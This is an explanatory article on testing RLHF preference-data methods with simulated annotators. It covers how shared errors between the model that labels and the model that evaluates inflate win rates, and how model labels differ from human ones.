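# Testing Preference-Data Methods with Simulated Annotators: Circular Validation and How to Check It

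## What is a simulated annotator, and why do researchers use one?

Preference data are records of which of two responses a rater thought better. Developers of language models use them to train assistants to give answers people like, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT and many later assistants. Good preference data are expensive, and raters contradict each other and themselves, so researchers look for better ways to collect, select or filter them. Testing such a method often takes thousands of labels, and sometimes a new set for every variant. Many researchers therefore use a simulated annotator, which is a model or formula that supplies the labels in place of a human rater. This makes the experiment cheaper, but its result is only as good as the simulated annotator's resemblance to the people it replaces.

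### From a preference pair to a win rate

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that choice but not the reason, which could have been accuracy, length or the polite caveat.

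With enough such labels a developer can train a reward model, a model that gives a response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), the probability that the rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that the rater picks the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.20, but it would be 1.70 if the rater had picked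 the Zuma answer. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Bradley-Terry makes a fairly strict assumption about raters, which real people may not satisfy. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives the example of a rater who prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. The formula then requires the rater to prefer A to C with a probability of about 0.778.

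Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model. If a model has reached the optimum of that penalised objective, the reward for a response equals the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for it to the starting model's, multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of the penalty, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt. Putting this implicit reward into the formula gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. With the constant at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability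 of the preferred response and halved that of the other has an implicit score gap of only 0.14, or a predicted preference of 53%, so training continues to widen the gap.

To find out whether any of this helped, researchers commonly compute a win rate, the share of prompts on which a rater prefers the new model's response to a reference model's. Dubois, Li and colleagues' *AlpacaFarm*, a 2023 simulator for methods that learn from feedback, used 805 instructions, with OpenAI's Davinci003 as the reference. A model that won on 443 of them would have a win rate of 55%. Zhang and Ranganath proved that the only evaluations that respect both the preferences in the data and how often each prompt and response occurs are forms of win rate. In their definition, the researcher chooses the prompts, the model and the reference, but the rater supplies the preference probabilities.

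A win rate always depends on who is rating. Raters label the training pairs and later score the finished model, and a machine can do either job.

### Four kinds of simulated annotator

The most direct substitute for a human annotator is a prompted language model. It receives annotation guidelines, two responses and perhaps some worked examples, and picks one of the responses. Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt failed to capture the variability of human labels, so they built 13 simulated annotators from different models, prompt formats and examples. They also randomly flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate people who are inconsistent with themselves.

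Researchers can also treat a trained reward model's scores as the truth, in which case they call it a gold reward model. It labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and the experimenter can later look up the "true" quality of any response. This makes it well suited to studying overoptimisation, where a learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Reward models can also be used to evaluate results. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the influence of annotator bias, uses a public reward model as the judge. That role alone doesn't show whether the model also resembles the source of the labels.

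A noise formula is an even simpler simulated annotator. Boltzmann choice is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score difference multiplied by a number β, called the rater's rationality. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at high β it picks the higher-scoring response almost every time. For the score gap of 1.5 above, the rater picks the better response 68% of the time at β = 0.5, 82% at β = 1, and 99% at β = 3. Researchers can instead flip a fixed share of labels regardless of the gap. A Boltzmann rater errs mostly on near-ties, while random flips affect easy pairs as often as hard ones. Both methods need scores, so researchers pair them with a game's points or a gold reward model.

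Finally, a researcher can prompt a model with a persona, based on either a demographic description or a particular person's record. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), for example, includes written profiles of how each annotator tends to label and explain, though it deals with labels and explanations rather than preference pairs. Personas appeal to researchers who study disagreement between raters, but the evidence for them is thin so far. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models given examples of an individual's past judgements were more accurate than chance, but not significantly more accurate than always guessing that individual's most frequent label. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on persona labels did worse when tested on human ones. On one hate-speech dataset, the persona of a male Muslim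 migrant matched two human annotators from the Western control group.

### Simulation and AI feedback

Language models also label preference pairs in ordinary training, outside experiments about people. The best-known case is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. As Lambert describes it, a model sees a prompt, two responses and principles from a written list, and picks the response that fits the principles better. Those labels then train the assistant. The developer wants the model's own application of the principles rather than a prediction of what a crowd-worker would have said, and may want the labels to differ from the average rater's opinion.

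Researchers use simulated annotators to draw conclusions about work with human annotators. For example, a researcher might test a new filter for doubtful labels on labels from GPT-4 and conclude that it would help a team working with human raters. The GPT-4 labels serve only as a substitute for human labels, so every systematic departure from human judgement is measurement error, which can make the filter look better or worse than it is. Dubois and colleagues consider a simulator successful if its ranking of methods correlates well with the ranking obtained by running the same methods with human labels and human evaluation.

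The code for the two uses can be identical, which is probably why they are so easily confused. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites AlpacaFarm for the idea that AI preferences could become an alternative to human ones. AlpacaFarm's own proposal was narrower. It was to develop methods in simulation, then train the best one on human feedback.

Biased labels can be harder to catch in simulation than in AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. In AI feedback, bias is a flaw in the product, and a later test with users can catch it. In simulation, the bias is in the measuring instrument, and nothing later will catch it if the study has no human stage.

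### Simulated feedback before language models

Simulated raters are older than chat assistants. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli tested a preference-learning method using feedback generated by their own statistical model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it was unclear whether that method could work with real human feedback.

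Their study used both human and synthetic raters. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. A synthetic oracle always chose the clip that had earned more reward in the underlying task. On eight robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and as efficient as the oracle's. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer synthetic labels.

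One exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did significantly better than the oracle's, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent learned more than it did from the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The human curves come from single runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), also found mixed results, with human labels doing about as well as the oracle's in most games, better in one, and clearly worse in three. The three worse results came from raters trying to coach the agent, which produced misaligned reward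 models, and from one game's sensitivity to labelling errors.

These gaps are not random noise around the oracle's answer. People were often judging by something other than the score.

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, including the rule for choosing which clips to compare, to see which mattered. They used synthetic labels for these tests. This sensibly saved on human labeling, but it meant that their evidence about how to design a method for human raters came largely from an oracle.

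Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tried to make the simulated annotator rate more like a person. They started with BLEU, which scores a translation by its word overlap with a reference translation. To imitate how people distort ratings, they rounded the score to a few levels, added random variation, and skewed it to be harsh or generous. They fitted the variation to real ratings of 7,200 sentences, where an individual could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation with an average score of 50 out of 100.

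With undistorted ratings, training raised the sentence-level score by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English. Making the ratings vary as much as human ratings do removed about 30% of that gain. Coarse ratings did no harm if the scale had at least six levels, and most skews reduced the gain by less than 10%. This is good evidence that the algorithm tolerates inconsistent raters, but not that readers would like the translations better, because the simulated ratings and the final score were both based on BLEU.

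By 2021, imperfect simulated annotators had become a standard research tool. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning with six simulated teachers. One was a perfect oracle, and each of the others differed from it in one way: choosing probabilistically (a Boltzmann model with β = 1), flipping 10% of labels, refusing to compare two poor clips, declaring ties, or giving more weight to the end of a clip. Two established algorithms learned fairly well from correct labels but often did poorly with the two teachers that sometimes gave wrong ones, a problem that testing with the oracle alone would not have revealed.

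### Why not just ask people?

Researchers use simulated annotators partly to save money. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs under a cent. AlpacaFarm reported that simulated comparisons were 45 times cheaper than those from crowd-workers. The savings matter most to academic groups, which could hardly enter the field otherwise.

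People are also slow, though not at the judging itself. The contractors in the 2017 study answered a typical query in three to five seconds. But they worked at uneven rates, and one contractor's irregular schedule left a visible mark on a robot's learning curve. Lee and colleagues considered human raters prohibitive for a benchmark, where the whole point is to try many algorithms quickly. A simulated teacher let them repeat their experiments ten times and report the spread, and it lets another laboratory rerun the same comparison later. (A commercial language model is less dependable in this respect, since its provider can change or withdraw it.)

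The scientifically interesting reason to simulate a rater is control. Researchers cannot directly observe what a human rater truly values, so an experiment with people cannot measure exactly how far a method's result is from the target. When the rater is a formula or a gold reward model, the target is known. Researchers can also adjust the rater's ability. Nguyen and colleagues could set the variation anywhere from a tenth of the human level to five times that level while keeping everything else the same. A prompted language model provides only part of this control. A researcher can swap in a weaker model or flip some labels, but has no independent record of the true preference behind the choices.

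How realistic such control makes a simulation depends on which human traits the researcher thinks to include. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three differences between its oracle and real raters: people give feedback in a less informative form, give less of it, and make errors. The method degraded gracefully when the experiments added noise, which the paper cites as grounds for "some confidence" that it will transfer to human labels. The paper names a trial with human labels as the next step. Its list leaves out consistent human preferences that the oracle doesn't share, such as those of the raters of Ant and Enduro, and random noise can't imitate these.

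## When does a test with simulated annotators become circular?

When a simulated annotator consistently differs from human judges, it does the most harm if the evaluator differs in the same way. Suppose GPT-4 labels the training pairs and tends to pick the longer answer, even when people wouldn't. The trained model learns to write longer answers. If GPT-4 also computes the win rate, the added length raises it, and the researcher reports a gain that human raters might not see.

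Statisticians call the general fault circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Reusing data isn't always a fault, though. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket rules against it and quotes a narrower condition from Kriegeskorte and colleagues: the inference fails if the test statistic depends on the selection criterion. For simulated annotators, the corresponding condition concerns their errors.

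### Shared error

Let H be the human value of a response, a score that reproduces people's preferences. The simulated annotator's score is S = H + b and the evaluator's is E = H + b′, where the errors b and b′ vary from response to response. Validation is circular when b and b′ are positively correlated, so that the evaluator tends to overrate the same responses as the simulated annotator. The correlated part of the two errors is called the shared error.

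An annotator that overrates every response equally does no harm, because preferences depend only on differences between ratings. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of labels. The harmful part of b is error that varies systematically between responses, such as a bias towards length, because a model can learn it.

A test can use a model as the evaluator without being circular. If b and b′ are uncorrelated, the evaluator gives no credit for the annotator's errors. But two models can share errors without anyone intending it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) defines circularity for search engines as a leak of the evaluation signal into the system under test. It warns that this can happen through training data or shared heuristics even when the system's developers and the evaluator work independently.

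What counts as an error depends on the claim. In a gold-reward experiment, the same reward model may supply both the labels and the final score. This is not circular if the researcher only wants to know how well a method recovers a known reward, because the gold score is then H and both errors are zero. The experiment becomes circular if the researcher concludes that people would like the result.

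Human evaluation can be circular too. If raters favour long answers both when they label and when they evaluate, their evaluations are good evidence of what people prefer but poor evidence of which answers are accurate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some human answers reflect no real attitude. If so, we can learn nothing from a model's agreement with them. Below, H means what people prefer, since claims are usually about preference.

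### How large the inflation can be

The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, where a system generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score S. Assume H, b and b′ are normally distributed with mean zero. H has variance 1, and the errors b and b′ each have variance s². The errors are independent of H and have correlation r with each other.

S then has variance 1 + s², so the kept response has an expected S of m√(1 + s²), where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Only part of this is human value. H makes up a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of the variance of S, and on average it makes up the same fraction of the kept response's score. (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has the same formula for a reward model that equals the gold reward plus independent noise.) The human gain is therefore

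m / √(1 + s²)

Choosing a high S also raises b′, because b′ is correlated with b. On average b′ rises by a fraction rs²/(1 + s²) of S. Adding this to the human gain gives the apparent gain:

m(1 + rs²) / √(1 + s²)

The evaluator thus inflates the human gain by a factor of 1 + rs².

With 16 responses, m is about 1.77. If s = 1, the errors vary as much as human value does, and the human gain is 1.25 standard deviations of H. An evaluator with independent errors would correctly report 1.25 on average. The evaluator would report 1.87 at r = 0.5 and 2.50 at r = 1, where it makes exactly the same errors as the annotator. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the labelling errors of three leading models from different companies.

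Researchers usually check a simulated annotator by measuring how often it agrees with people, but this doesn't detect the problem. For two random responses, the difference in S and the difference in H have a correlation of 1/√(1 + s²), or 0.71 here. Two such normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the agreement rate is 75%. (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs to overoptimisation.) That is a good rate, given that Dubois and colleagues found that a single human rater matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time.

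The evaluator would also agree with people on 75% of pairs, whatever r is. A researcher could therefore validate the annotator and the evaluator separately against human labels and still not know whether the test was circular. For example, *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (2026) uses one DeepSeek model for selection and a stronger one for evaluation. It acknowledges that the two may share biases and responds by measuring the evaluator's agreement with human annotators, which gives an idea of s but not of r. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set for judges, human annotators verified all the model-made labels, which should reduce b itself.

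More accurate annotators reduce the inflation, because s is squared in the formula. At s = 0.5, the agreement rate is 85%, and the inflation at r = 0.5 falls from 50% to 12.5%. Selecting from more responses increases the inflation in absolute terms. With s = 1 and r = 0.5, the apparent gain exceeds the human gain by 0.62 for the best of 16 responses and by about 1.15 for the best of 1,024.

This calculation probably makes simulation look more reliable than it is. In it, human value always rises with S, only more slowly. But in the experiments from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold reward eventually fell, which independent normal noise cannot explain. In such a case, a circular test could show an improvement even though people would judge the results to be worse.

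Clarke and Dietz (2024) report something close to the r = 1 case in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They took the systems that competed in a 2024 search evaluation and reordered each system's results using ratings from Umbrela, a language-model judge. The reordering consistently improved the systems according to human ratings. But when Umbrela's ratings were also used to score the systems, twelve of them scored above 0.95 out of 1, while the same twelve scored 0.68 to 0.72 on human ratings. Among the top 60 systems, Umbrela and people disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% after it. Among the top five, the two rankings were negatively correlated after the reordering. People had judged only 27 queries, so the exact order at the top is uncertain.

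### How a worse method can win

Inflation is more serious when some methods exploit the shared error more than others, because it can then change their ranking. Suppose method A raises H by 0.3 and leaves the shared error unchanged. Method B raises H by only 0.1 but raises the shared error by 0.4, perhaps because it selects training pairs in which the preferred answer is much longer. The evaluator's score would rise by 0.5 for B and 0.3 for A, so B would rank first even though people would prefer A.

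Again with s = 1, people prefer A's responses to a reference model's 58% of the time, and B's 53% of the time. The evaluator prefers A's 56% of the time and B's 60%. Readers of a paper that reported only the evaluator's win rates would see nothing odd. The evaluator still rates B above A as long as it shares more than half of the error that B exploits.

A method like B has plenty of model biases to exploit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied surface features, such as length, that bias models trained to predict preferences. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

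A circular test can also hide a real improvement. Suppose method C removes padding, which raises H by 0.3 and lowers the shared error by 0.4. It scores −0.1, so the researcher drops it. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes this argument about search evaluation. No system can score higher than the answer key, so if a model writes the key, a better system loses points wherever it is right and the model is wrong. Soboroff allows an exception for an evaluator that has information the systems lack, such as human judgements on the same test questions.

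High accuracy doesn't prevent bias if the errors are correlated with the thing under study. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a simulation in which 90% accurate labels biased an estimated effect by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same point with simulated medical records, and adds that two annotators with similar overall accuracy can produce very different biases. In a test of preference-data methods, the thing under study is the choice of method, so an error that method B exploits and method A doesn't is correlated with it.

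### The same problem in synthetic surveys

Researchers who use language models as survey respondents face a version of this problem. A model writes an answer in the character of a respondent, and often the same model then converts that answer into a rating from 1 to 5. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, compares this to asking a student to grade their own exam. Writing a response and scoring it should be independent. If one model does both, the ratings look more reliable than they are, and the match between text and rating shows only that the model's outputs are consistent with each other. Here b is the writer's error about how, say, a fairly satisfied customer talks, and b′ is the rater's error about the same thing.

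Vera Pichardo had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers, each aimed at a particular rating. Claude, GPT-4o and a text-similarity method then rated them. Claude did no better than GPT-4o on its own text, matching the target on 73% of answers while GPT-4o matched it on 75%. The two models gave the same rating 86% of the time, and both tended to rate too low. Their errors had variances of 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.87 for the text-similarity method, which matched the target only half the time.

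Vera Pichardo interprets the small variances as false precision common to language models. That seems doubtful, because a more accurate rater would also have smaller errors. The errors were also measured against the ratings that the prompts asked for, not against human ratings of the finished text. A more useful result is that replacing Claude with GPT-4o as the rater hardly changed the pattern of errors, so a rule against a model rating its own text would have made little difference here.

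### Two sources of labels, two kinds of evaluator

A researcher can find where a simulated result goes wrong by varying the label source and the evaluator separately. The table shows the question each combination answers and the gain from the best-of-16 example at s = 1 and r = 0.5. For simplicity, it treats human labels as error-free.

| | Simulated evaluator | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated labels** | Does the method work on the simulator's own terms? (1.87) | Do people prefer a model trained on simulated labels? (1.25) |
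| **Human labels** | Does the evaluator recognise gains from human labels? (1.77) | Does the method work for people? (1.77) |

The top row holds the model fixed and changes the evaluator, so the difference between 1.87 and 1.25 is the inflation. The right-hand column holds the evaluators fixed and changes the labels, so the difference between 1.25 and 1.77 is the loss from using simulated labels. The left-hand column is misleading because the simulated evaluator rates simulated labels above perfect human ones. With s = 1, this happens whenever r is above 0.41, so researchers who use only a model as judge could conclude that people are worse annotators.

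Method transfer and model transfer are two kinds of success that are easy to confuse. Method transfer means that a method that ranks high in simulation also ranks high when researchers rerun it with human labels. Testing this requires running several methods twice, once with simulated labels and a simulated evaluator and once with human labels and human evaluators. Model transfer means that people also prefer a model trained on simulated labels. Testing this requires human evaluators but no human labels for training.

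Method transfer means that methods rank the same with simulated labels as with human ones. Model transfer means that people like the models trained on simulated labels. Either can happen without the other. If simulated labels weaken every method by the same amount, the ranking holds even though none of the resulting models is much good. People may also like a model trained on simulated labels even if a different method would have done best with human labels. Dubois and colleagues designed their simulator for method transfer, and it did much better at that than at model transfer.

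A check on model transfer can be fairly small. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tests a method that labels preference pairs with a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. It evaluated the method with a language model as judge, then added a small human evaluation to rule out an artefact of the judge. The two evaluations agreed on the direction of all six comparisons, which is decent evidence that the gains did not come from the judge alone, but not much evidence of their size.

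### Which claims need people?

Simulation can establish claims that aren't about people, such as that the code works and that training is stable. It can also show how a method behaves under stated assumptions, for example that a filter finds most of the bad labels when a tenth of all labels are flipped at random. Such a result is valid as long as it is reported with its assumptions.

Simulation can also show that a method fails even in favourable conditions. If a method can't recover a gold reward from plentiful labels that fit its own assumptions, it is unlikely to work with human raters. This reasoning holds only if the evaluator scores the actual target and the labels contain the information the method needs. Method C was an improvement, yet it failed when scored by a biased evaluator. In the 2017 robot experiments, the four-legged robot learned better from human labels than from the oracle's,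 so a poor result with simulated labels doesn't always mean a poor one with people.

The claim that people will prefer the result is about H, but a simulated evaluator measures H + b′. Running more prompts makes the estimate of H + b′ more precise but does not remove b′.

The claim that a method saves human labels also needs to be tested with human annotators. If a method reaches the same score as its baseline with half as many GPT-4 labels, the test shows only a saving in GPT-4 labels. Converting that into human labels requires an exchange rate between the two, and there's no reason to expect the rate to be constant. In the 2017 study, it varied between robotics tasks. It could also differ between the new method and its baseline, which would change the size of the saving or even turn it into a loss.

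It is harder to judge whether a test is circular when it is meant to show that one method beats another. Hullman and colleagues consider unadjusted simulation suitable for much exploratory research but not for confirming a hypothesis about people. One approach they discuss is to try many designs in simulation and test only the promising ones with human participants. For preference data, that could mean simulating twenty filters and paying for human labels for only the best three.

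Even this use requires the simulation to separate good ideas from bad ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A positive result from a simulator like that is almost no evidence that the effect exists in people. Simulated annotators may well do better at comparing two responses, which is a different task from taking part in a psychology experiment. But a researcher can only find out by running some of the methods with people, including a few that did badly in simulation.

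## How do labels from models differ from labels from people?

Language models now choose the same response as a person about as often as another person would, but their errors are less random than people's. Models favour certain features, such as length, and their answers vary little when the same question is repeated. When researchers prompt them to imitate different people, the imitations differ from one another less than real people do.

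### How to read an agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which two raters choose the same response. Two raters who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs, so a rate of 75% is only halfway between chance and perfection. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their overall share of each label but assigned the labels at random. If researchers shuffle the order of the responses and make raters pick one, chance agreement is close to 50%, and kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 75% then gives a kappa of about 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters.

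Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost all the labels are the same. Suppose two raters check 100 responses for safety. Both pass 94 of them, and each flags three that the other passed. They agree on 94% of the responses, but each passes 97%, so chance agreement is 94.2% and kappa is slightly below zero. Kappa is this low because the raters never flagged the same response. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of one of the two labels. Here that estimate is 5.8%, so AC1 is 0.94, which reflects how rarely the raters disagreed.

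In *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), people checked machine-written scenarios, and nearly all of the scenarios passed. Raw agreement was 96.3% and AC1 was 0.962. A third statistic, which sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of the labels, was 0.926. These statistics give similar results for preference pairs in shuffled order, but when a label is rare, as "harmful" often is, a researcher should also report the raw counts.

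Researchers usually compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, which they treat as the upper limit. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a taxonomy of Chinese university subjects to generate a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4. As a check, three PhD students and six language models labelled the same 300 pairs.

| Raters compared | Range of agreement | Average |
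|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.7–80.0% | 78.4% |
| A person and a model | 74.3–90.3% | 82.9% |
| Two models | 89.6–96.0% | 92.7% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the model labels reliably reflect human preferences. The models did agree with the students more often than the students agreed with each other. This can happen because the slips and quirks of both people reduce agreement between them, while a model that always gave the typical human answer would add none of its own.

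By a rough calculation, the true ceiling might be about 88%. Suppose each student gives the typical answer with probability a, independently of the others. Two students then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and an agreement rate of 78.4% implies that a is about 0.88. A model that always gave the typical answer would match a student at that rate, so the actual average of 83% leaves some room for improvement.

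The same calculation suggests that the models share errors. To match a student 83% of the time, a model must give the typical answer on about 94% of pairs. Two such models with independent errors would agree with each other on 88% of pairs, but these agreed on 93%. When one model departed from the typical human answer, another did too about 40% of the time, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. These numbers are imprecise because there were only three students, all with research interests in computer science, and they could declare ties. Still, agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are right.

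The choice of ceiling can also change how good a model looks. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether suggested website improvements were useful, a yes-or-no judgement rather than a choice between two responses. The model was too generous, with a false positive rate of 43%, and its kappa with the majority vote of three experts was 0.40. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised kappa to 0.48. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.724, so they rate the judge with the added sentence at 67% of human agreement. A newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.591, or 82% of human agreement.

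However, the experts agreed that well only after a debate, which changed nine labels and raised their Fleiss' kappa from 0.38 to 0.72. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the lower figure would make it look better than the experts, but unfairly, because GPT-5.4 was scored against their majority vote, which is less noisy than any one expert's labels and therefore easier to agree with. A fairer comparison would measure how well each expert's labels from before the debate agree with the majority of the others. With only 43 suggestions, all of these figures are uncertain.

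### Which responses do models favour?

An agreement rate counts a judge's errors but doesn't show whether they consistently favour a certain kind of response, such as longer ones.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured these tastes using 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The pairs came from SciArena, a platform where researchers choose the better of two answers with citations. Four open models judged the same pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A regression estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning with the other features held fixed. The table gives the change in percentage points when an answer's lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

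| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| More content the other answer lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |

Labels from Llama, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, although the researchers' labels didn't. Skywork, the only one of the four models trained specifically as a judge, showed no preference for longer answers but penalised extra citations almost four times as heavily as people did. A model trained on Llama's labels would probably learn to write longer answers, while one trained on Skywork's would probably learn to cite less. Hou and colleagues warn that choosing a judge by its accuracy alone can hide such differences.

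People's tastes also depend on the setting. In a second dataset of 169 pairs, human annotators favoured longer answers by 21 points per standard deviation, more than any of the models did. They also penalised answers by 10 points when the in-text citations didn't match the reference list, which none of the models reliably did. The annotators could look at the cited sources and the models could not, which may explain part of the gap. A model's length bias is therefore relative to particular people on a particular task, and the model may favour longer answers more or less than they do.

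Asking a model to judge fairly is not enough to make it do so. When Hou and colleagues told model judges to ignore length, only 1–3% of the judges' decisions changed.

Correcting for length statistically works better. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, computes win rates from a language model's judgments, and developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two responses. The benchmark then estimates what the win rate would have been if the responses had been the same length.

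Suppose the judge prefers a new model's answers 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of this to length. Removing that part leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%. The real calculation does this separately for each instruction and then averages. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the AlpacaEval leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

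The correction is a large improvement, but it has limits. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model. If a new method makes nearly all of a model's answers longer, the regression has to extrapolate how short ones would have scored, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The correction also removes the benefit of length where people want longer answers, as in Hou and colleagues' second dataset, and it doesn't adjust for the judge's other preferences.

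Position bias is easier to deal with. Models tend to give a higher score to the response in a particular slot, so Jin and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the scores. Even without this step, random ordering turns position bias into noise, because the order is then unrelated to the responses. The bias inflates a result only if the researcher keeps putting the new model's response in the favoured slot.

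Swapping the order of the responses does not remove a judge's bias towards a format or style, because each response keeps its format and style in either position. Many judges favour lists and headings, and some favour text that resembles their own output or a related model's.

Labels from models can also reflect different priorities from labels from people. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how annotators choose when principles conflict, such as when an accurate answer to a medical question might alarm the patient. In two safety datasets, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the principles quite differently from the human annotators. Reward models trained on the human labels came much closer to the human ranking. This is a good reason to train a simulated annotator on human labels from the same task instead of just prompting a general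 model.

### Do model labels vary enough?

Models contradict each other and themselves much less than people do, and it is tempting to treat this as reliability.

A model judge can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 responses three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the responses, and the other for 92%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human rating. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain these low correlations, because their scores had an unusually high average correlation of 0.97 with each other. The judges were weak models and the responses came from a version of GPT-2, so the low correlations are weak evidence about current judges.

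A single label also leaves out how much people disagree, such as when 55% prefer one response and 45% prefer the other. Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries about conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference, such as whether to remove your shoes at a host's home when you would rather not. Models could match the majority's choice but captured the spread and uncertainty of people's answers poorly, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

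If simulated annotators rarely disagree, a test can underrate or overrate a preference-data method. A useful filter for contested pairs may look useless because the data contains so few of them. A method that fails when raters are inconsistent may look fine because the test includes little inconsistency.

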